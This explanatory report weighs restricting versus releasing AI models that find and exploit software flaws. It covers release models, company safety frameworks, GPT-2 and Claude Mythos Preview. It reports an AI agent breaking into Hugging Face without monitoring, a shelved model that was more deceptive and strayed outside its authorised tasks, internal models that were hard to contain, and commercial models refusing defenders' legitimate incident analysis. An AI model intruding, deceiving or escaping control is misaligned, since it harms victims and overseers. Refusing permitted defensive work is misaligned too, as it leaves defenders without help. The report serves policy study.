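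An incident in July 2026 shows how a restriction can delay a defender. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later linked the intrusion to its own internal tests. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Commey treats the case cautiously because nobody ran a matched comparison or measured how often such refusals happen.

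### Why this does not settle the matter

Restricting the model can be better than releasing it even when adversaries are faster, because the restriction still takes 27% of the discounted access away from people who would use it to attack hospitals. Defenders lose 33%, but the adversaries' loss outweighs theirs if an adversary with the model does more than about 1.24 times as much harm as a defender with it prevents.

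Opportunists strengthen the case for restriction, because they rarely find substitutes and would gain nearly the whole capability from a release.

Whether release helps adversaries or defenders more can also depend on when the effect is measured. In the paper's baseline, the model is a little more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Release adds more to whichever group has the larger product of the model's usefulness to it and the chance that it would otherwise still lack a substitute. Six months after release, that product is 0.68 for adversaries and 0.67 for defenders. After a year it is 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, because a larger share of adversaries than of defenders would have found a substitute anyway. Defenders start to gain more than adversaries at about seven months.

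In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to access, Commey derives a threshold for the adversaries' rate above which broad release is better than control. At a rate of 0.95, control prevents 27% of the discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with immediate access. Release is better if its other effects are worth more than preventing that harm. These effects include stronger defence and wider use of the model, minus opportunistic misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. The share of harm prevented shrinks as adversaries get faster, and it reaches zero for a state that already has an equivalent model. But if opportunists would do enough damage, control is better at any rate, and there is no threshold.

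### When a head start is real

Giving selected defenders the model first may avoid the choice between these groups, but it gives those defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. Early access doesn't protect anyone while the repaired software is still waiting to be tested.

If defenders deploy at a constant rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at the rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, Commey's fifth proposition gives the chance of success as

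μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With a deployment rate of 2 a year (an average of six months), the baseline adversary rate of 0.95 and a window of half a year, the first factor is 2/2.95, or 0.678, and the second is 1 − e^(−1.475), or 0.771. Their product, about 52%, is the chance that deployment finishes first and within the window. In about 25% of cases the adversaries get a substitute first, and in the remaining 23% the window closes before either side finishes.

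Doubling the window to a year raises the chance of success from 52% to 64%. Keeping the window at six months and doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 74%. At the original speed, the chance would be only 68% even with an endless window, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes while the defenders work. In a harsher example, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, and a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time. Commey therefore recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems.

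Landolt and colleagues view such windows more favourably because their analysis leaves out substitutes. In their game, an attacker and a defender race each week to exploit or repair the same flaws, and the attacker stays one model generation behind until the public release. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best window is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 per round under immediate release to 0.27. The success rates in the game come from a panel of AI-simulated experts, so the exact length of the window deserves little weight.

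The game usefully shows that releasing a better model to both sides at once makes attacks more frequent, because the defender has more steps to complete and then has to wait for users to install the patch. But at Commey's baseline rate, adversaries would have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute within those 168 days, a risk that a developer relying on the full period would have overlooked.

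The 52% also leaves out some of what a window achieves. Defenders who finish late may still finish sooner than they would have without early access, and opportunists have to wait in the meantime. But the calculation follows one representative deployment and ignores patches that don't work and selected partners who leak the model. The effect of a window also depends on the size of the selected group, which has a defensive reach of 0.48 in Commey's baseline, compared with 1.00 for everyone after an open release. The volunteer who maintains an obscure but widely used library may well be outside that group.

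### What the parameter scans show

In the full version of Commey's model, large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. This version scores all four policies, and scores closer to zero are better. The last column comes from a scan of 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of open access.

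| Policy | Score with baseline inputs | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Adversaries are faster than defenders in the baseline, yet the best policy there begins with a restriction lasting 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is so close to the model's two-year maximum.

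The percentages describe the input ranges Commey chose, not the probability that a policy is right, and they change a lot with those ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. Many of the defender-first window's wins are also close to ties.

In the main scan, controlled access accounts for 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution and 12.9% in the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters for opportunistic misuse, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness grow. A debate only about how soon China or a criminal gang will catch up therefore leaves out the inputs that affect the result most.

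### Where the model is too simple

A constant rate means that a substitute is equally likely to arrive in any week, but real substitutes often arrive with a particular release. With deployment at a rate of 2 a year and a six-month window, the chance of a head start is 49% if a rival publishes an equivalent model after exactly four months, and 63% if it does so after a year. A developer that knows a rival's plans should use them instead of an average rate. The rate might also depend on the restriction, since a state that cannot buy access to a model has more reason to steal it.

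The model also treats the two groups' searches as independent. If a foreign laboratory publishes comparable weights, adversaries and defenders can download them on the same day, which closes the gap between the two groups as long as both have the hardware to run the weights. If someone steals the weights instead, usually only the thief benefits. Two restrictions with the same average delays could therefore have quite different effects, depending on how substitutes spread.

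In the model, access is all or nothing, but a real substitute may provide only part of the capability. An older AI system might find flaws as well as the restricted one but be much worse at turning them into a working attack. Withholding the newer system would then still delay the attack, even if a benchmark for finding flaws showed no difference between the two.

None of the scans varies the discount rate, which affects how much a delay is worth. At 0.35 a year, controlled access removes 27% of sophisticated adversaries' discounted access. At 0.05 it would remove only 5%, because a wait of about a year is a small part of a long future. People who care a lot about the distant future should therefore value a temporary delay less, unless somebody uses the time to make a lasting improvement in defence.

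The biggest weakness is that all the baseline figures are illustrative assumptions. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, but this lag between releases is not the time a particular gang or hospital needs to start using a substitute. A developer that gives defenders early access could measure at least one of the missing figures by recording how long each partner takes to deploy a fix after receiving the model.

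## How companies decide to hold a model back

The developer of a flaw-finding model usually knows the most about what it can do and, in most cases, also decides whether to release it. Several companies have tried to make that decision more predictable by publishing frameworks that state which abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models without underestimating their abilities.

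Three of the most important frameworks belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three began as voluntary documents, though some laws now require companies to follow what they publish.

### What each framework requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known kind of weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the few specialists able to design a new kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill at deception to sabotage the company or government that relies on them. The fourth covers systems that automate research, especially AI research. None of the four covers hacking, although Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview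 because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks hacking, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. A model rates High in one of these areas if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates Critical if it could create new routes to such harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model for hacking as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

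The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests with an alert set below each level, so that it has time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches that level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, evasion of human control |
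| What triggers action | A judgement that the model has crossed a threshold | A rating of High or Critical | An alert in early-warning tests, then a critical capability level |
| Which safeguards suffice | For weapons, protections at least as strong as the present ones; for the rest, planned measures and a published account of the risk | Enough to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Enough to support a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
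| Who signs off | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance council |
| If safeguards fall short | The company must delay in two situations that depend on competitors, and may delay in any other | No release at High; at Critical, no further development until the company has set adequate standards | No general release until the council approves |

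At all three companies, the people who sign off on a release work for the company that wants to sell the model. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it.

### What recent revisions changed

The largest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others do not. Anthropic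 argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes one of their original goals as a "forcing function". If a company can't train a stronger model until it has better protections, its staff have an urgent reason to build them. Anthropic now hopes to get the same effect by publishing a roadmap of safety goals and grading itself against them. This incentive is probably weaker, because the next model can go ahead even if a team misses a goal.

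Anthropic tightened other parts. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of these reports, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction. But the July revision also requires Anthropic to show the fully unredacted report to only 200 or more employees, where previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read it.

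OpenAI's 2025 revision also loosened some parts of its framework and tightened others. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later Google DeepMind, which had access to much the same research, added harmful manipulation to its own list. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without that threshold, a developer could satisfy the rule with a safeguard in which it had only moderate confidence.

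OpenAI is revising the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that most of the document dates from 2023 and that the company considered it a poor fit for the systems it was building.

### How the trigger can fail

All of these rules depend on the company noticing that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for all models at or above a certain level of ability. Constantin estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, which helps explain why a company might have monitored only the models it already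 considered dangerous.

Tests can underestimate a model simply because they leave out basic techniques. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its evaluations had not used techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best attempt. Suppose the flaw-finder breaks into a practice network on 10% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who lets it try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9^20).

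Even with perfect tests, somebody has to decide whether the results cross the threshold. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number. Anthropic has tried harder to be exact about its threshold for automated research, and the attempt shows how difficult this is. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. If computing power and better methods together used to make AI training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

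In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its old speed, even if progress would have slowed sharply without them. The choice is defensible for detecting runaway acceleration, which is the company's aim. But it means that a laboratory could depend heavily on AI to do its research and still stay below the threshold.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model did not cross the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which was sensible given that the test no longer gave a clear answer.

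Subjective assessments matter more when the person making them has a stake in the result. Outside organisations do test models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but OpenAI still assigns the rating. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers have no veto, but they can publish their disagreement within 30 days of receiving the report, unless the review is private. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not assess whether its decisions were good.

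### Who has to prove what

A company's trigger can require it to act only if tests show danger, or to act unless tests show safety. Suppose that after a month of testing, the flaw-finder's developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can break into power stations. The developer would add no safeguards under a rule that requires them only when the chance is at least 50%, but it would add them under a rule that requires them unless the chance is below 5%. Both rules give the same result for models that are clearly harmless or clearly dangerous, so the choice between them matters only when the evidence is unclear, which is increasingly the case.

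Anthropic adopted the second kind of rule in 2024 by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. OpenAI applied this kind of rule to Astra, then an upcoming model, in August 2026. Its tests had not shown that Astra met the definition of Critical for hacking, but the company concluded that it could not rule this out. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

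A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends the idea from release to training. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and that this documentation should ideally become as rigorous as a safety case. The company calls this standard an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

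An honest company may be unable to meet a rule that requires proof of safety, as with the strong precautionary principle. A less scrupulous company may meet it easily, because it judges its own argument. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic repeatedly calls for "a strong argument" and admits that developers may disagree about what counts as one. It thinks that third parties should eventually decide. Until they do, the requirement makes a company write down its reasoning, which gives critics something to examine, but the company can still approve weak reasoning.

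### The Astra models

OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 are the best available record of how a company applies its safety framework under pressure. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for hacking, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, it published the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

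On a strict reading of the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model rated Critical until it has worked out what protection such a model needs. On November 17 it launched two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, having evidently decided that its new safeguards were enough. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* notes that both have Critical ratings for hacking. A model with the framework's highest rating can therefore be released if OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient.

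OpenAI did hold back a model between those launches. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

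This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a commercially important release. The deciding problem, though, was the model's behavior rather than a new level of hacking or weapons ability, so outsiders following only the capability ratings would not have predicted the decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a process with more points at which a model can be held back. A model moves from research to use by employees, and then to release to outside users. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests, studies the alerts from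 internal use and lets outside parties test its most capable models. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter evidence requirements slow its releases.

The middle stage deserves the most attention, because employees use a model that can access the internet and company systems while the public has no access to it. A model could pass the first review, fail the second and remain in daily use inside the company.

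Less than a week later, on November 24, Mills described a similar situation in Axios. According to the report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and some of those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

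The sources were anonymous and chose to speak to a reporter, so the report can't show what share of employees agree with them. But it does reveal a gap in frameworks built mainly around release. If the employees are right, withholding these models protects the public from misuse by customers but doesn't protect the companies from what the models do on internal networks.

### Do companies keep their promises?

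In 2023 the US government obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on these commitments by applying a detailed rubric to what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On securing model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

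These scores depend as much on what companies disclose as on what they do, so a company gets a zero if it guards its weights well but never mentions it, and may get full marks for security measures it describes but neglects. Companies also publish their own accounts. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for a summit in Paris, reports steady progress. Such accounts are useful for learning what a company claims to do, but they aren't independent evidence that the company did it.

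The White House commitments are also broader and vaguer than the companies' own frameworks. For the frameworks, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases.

Anthropic reported four lapses from its first year under the policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy, left out the prompting techniques mentioned above, and in one area did not design its tests to establish the required safety margin. It judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. They do look small, and few companies publish such a list. But Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the numerical margin.

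A company can also change a rule shortly before it would apply. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model, from the threats its next security level had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level. Anthropic argued that the main danger from such a model was many people using a jailbreak to make weapons with it, and that theft by a few employees would hardly change the risk. That argument may well be right, but a rule the company can rewrite a week before it applies gives outsiders little assurance.

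Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google of breaking an international pledge on safety testing and transparency. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. The company said it was meeting its public commitments. The two sides agreed on the dates but disagreed about whether the pledge required Google to publish the documents at launch.

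The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was also about wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released the model, its first with a High rating for hacking, without the protections against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The company that wrote the rule also interpreted it and tested whether the model met the condition. Five months later, the Hugging Face attack went unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated another model, which makes its confidence in such tests look misplaced.

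In each case here, the rule in the company's own framework was vague enough, or easy enough to amend, that the company could claim to have followed it.

### When a rival might release first

Companies have a reason to want flexible rules. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that finds software flaws and must decide whether to release it. If only one releases its model, that company gains customers and the other loses them. If both release, neither gains an advantage, and attacks using the models damage both companies. The figures in the table are invented, and each cell gives A's result first.

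| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −3, +4 |
| **A releases** | +4, −3 | −2, −2 |

If company B holds its model back, company A does better by releasing (4 instead of 0). If B releases, A still does better by releasing (−2 instead of −3). The same is true for B, so both release and each gets −2, although each would have gotten 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

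A company that promises to hold whatever happens loses 3 if its rival doesn't make the same promise. This is essentially why Anthropic abandoned its unconditional pause. A conditional promise, to hold unless the other releases, can work better. Suppose the figures build up evenly over a year. If A releases first and B follows after a fraction f of the year, A gets 4f − 2(1 − f), or 6f − 2. This is negative when f is less than a third, so a company that expects its rival to follow within four months gains nothing by going first.

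A clause that lets a company relax its restrictions if its rival releases a model can discourage the rival from releasing only if each company can see what the other is doing. A public launch is easy to see, but a company that uses a restricted model internally to speed up its research may gain an advantage without its rival noticing. If one company mistakenly believes the other is about to release, it will release its own model, and the clause will have caused a release it was meant to prevent.

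The companies' clauses differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after confirming what a rival has released, so if it is unsure, the safeguards stay. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model (one past the automated-research threshold) only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for that model's safety. Otherwise it may delay but doesn't have to. Since companies reveal little about their unreleased models, the evidence is usually unclear, and Anthropic's duty to delay may seldom apply.

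The table also covers only the two companies. B reduces its own loss from 3 to 2 by following A, even if B's release does further damage to hospitals.

Both companies would be better off if they agreed to hold their models back together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which also warned that consensus might be hard to reach. In November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had proposed shared limits, with perplexity as a common measure.

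Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives a probability of one in eight to each word that comes next has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute, so it suits an agreement between competitors. But a company could train its model specifically to hack, making it much more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

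On November 30, OpenAI followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold, and they would use perplexity alongside other tests. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it. If an agreement lacked those details, A and B in the two-company example could disagree about whether either had broken it.

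## Early access for chosen users

Companies A and B could only withhold a model or release it. A real developer can also release it in stages, starting with a few users. Somebody then has to choose the first users, check who they are, decide what they may do, watch them, and judge when to let in more.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to publish the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how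 many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four versions, from smallest to largest. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Four research institutions studied the larger versions before their public release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that, after extensive negotiation, each partner signed a non-commercial agreement, used the model through a secure interface, or did both.

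The partners' results informed OpenAI's later release decisions. Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. The small difference between the top two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full version. But a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

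OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse", but its staff had mostly watched public forums and could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. For most of the nine months, OpenAI also had not published the version that worried it most. On the forums, staff found some talk of misuse, which faded by mid-May. They blamed the talk on press coverage of the launch, which makes it a small example of an attention hazard.

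By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish his copy and changed his mind after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published theirs. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that delaying a release only works if the model is hard to replicate. This is a small example of the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision to publish made a copy available even though others had held back.

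OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, because it wanted to give the field a complete test case. The final months of delay probably protected very few people. Oren Etzioni, whose institute released its own language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Claude Mythos Preview

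The flaw-finding model used as an example so far closely resembles Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, but did not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

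Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have similar models and that some would be less careful with them, so defenders should start repairing software now. The effort, called Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the security and networking firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own products and open-source code for flaws, and to test their own systems by attacking them.

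Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) At those prices, a job that reads 10 million tokens of code and writes 1 million costs $375, which a bank could easily afford but a volunteer might not. Anthropic values the credits at its own prices, so the offer probably cost it much less than $100 million.

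On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the code of any new member could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well they fit the criterion that an attack could be catastrophic.

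Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first. On June 2 it wrote that it had not built good enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It was difficult to make the safeguards strong without blocking legitimate work.

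One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes some high-risk questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too. It had apparently given up some precision to make the safeguards strong. That is a reasonable trade for the many customers who never ask about hacking. But a developer can nearly always make safeguards stronger by blocking more, so nobody outside Anthropic could have used its condition to predict the release date.

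The condition also did not include defenders' progress. Commey advised tying an early-access window to milestones like tested patches, and by late May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. But Fable 5 blocks the riskiest requests, so defenders kept their head start for as long as those blocks worked.

### How much Anthropic was holding back

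Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify these restrictions. The best independent answer is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It distinguishes the ability to find a flaw in software from the ability to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would forbid. Anthropic had described the two abilities together.

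Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes one of Anthropic's own tests, in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

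The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves people a lot of checking.

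In April 2026, a criminal could already find many security holes with public tools, but would have had much more trouble turning them into attacks. Anthropic was therefore withholding the ability that attackers lacked. Defenders outside the programme lost less than the announcement implied, because they too could search for holes with public models.

Epoch's estimate also suggests that the window lasts roughly seven months. A model that far ahead of the trend in April should be typical for a leading developer by November, and OpenAI's Astra had its Critical rating for hacking by September.

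Benchmarks differ from real attacks. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, turns off standard security protections that a real target would probably have on. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought governments' reactions went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in practice. However, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps, which are closer to what a real intruder does. Measured observers on both sides seem to think there was a good case for caution in April, even if the case for alarm was weaker.

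### From stages to permanent tiers

OpenAI soon followed a similar approach, limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) noted that OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for its limits on Mythos. OpenAI then gave vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, so that they could hunt for bugs, study malware and analyse attacks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests that suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch is sceptical of such comparisons, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and several of the benchmarks were too easy to show differences between the models.

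The ordinary GPT-5.5 was already public, so OpenAI was restricting permission more than ability. Anthropic's paired models work similarly. Everyone can use Fable 5, which has its hacking abilities blocked, and approved organisations can use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer blocks. The public can still use a strong model for everything else. But a good jailbreak of the public version may give a criminal much of what the developer meant to reserve for defenders, whereas in April no jailbreak of a public Claude model could have given anyone Mythos Preview's abilities.

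On September 30, Google restricted access to the whole of its most powerful general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use Argon at first, and that Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) had taken the same approach with a smaller hacking model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it offered only to governments and trusted partners without publishing how it would select them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

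Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that Google would widen access to Argon once it was convinced that the model was sufficiently robust. The next users would be paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, but Kanchwala, in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, found no confirmed date for a general launch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has sections on resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. These are sensible things to measure before widening access, although Google decides what counts as sufficient.

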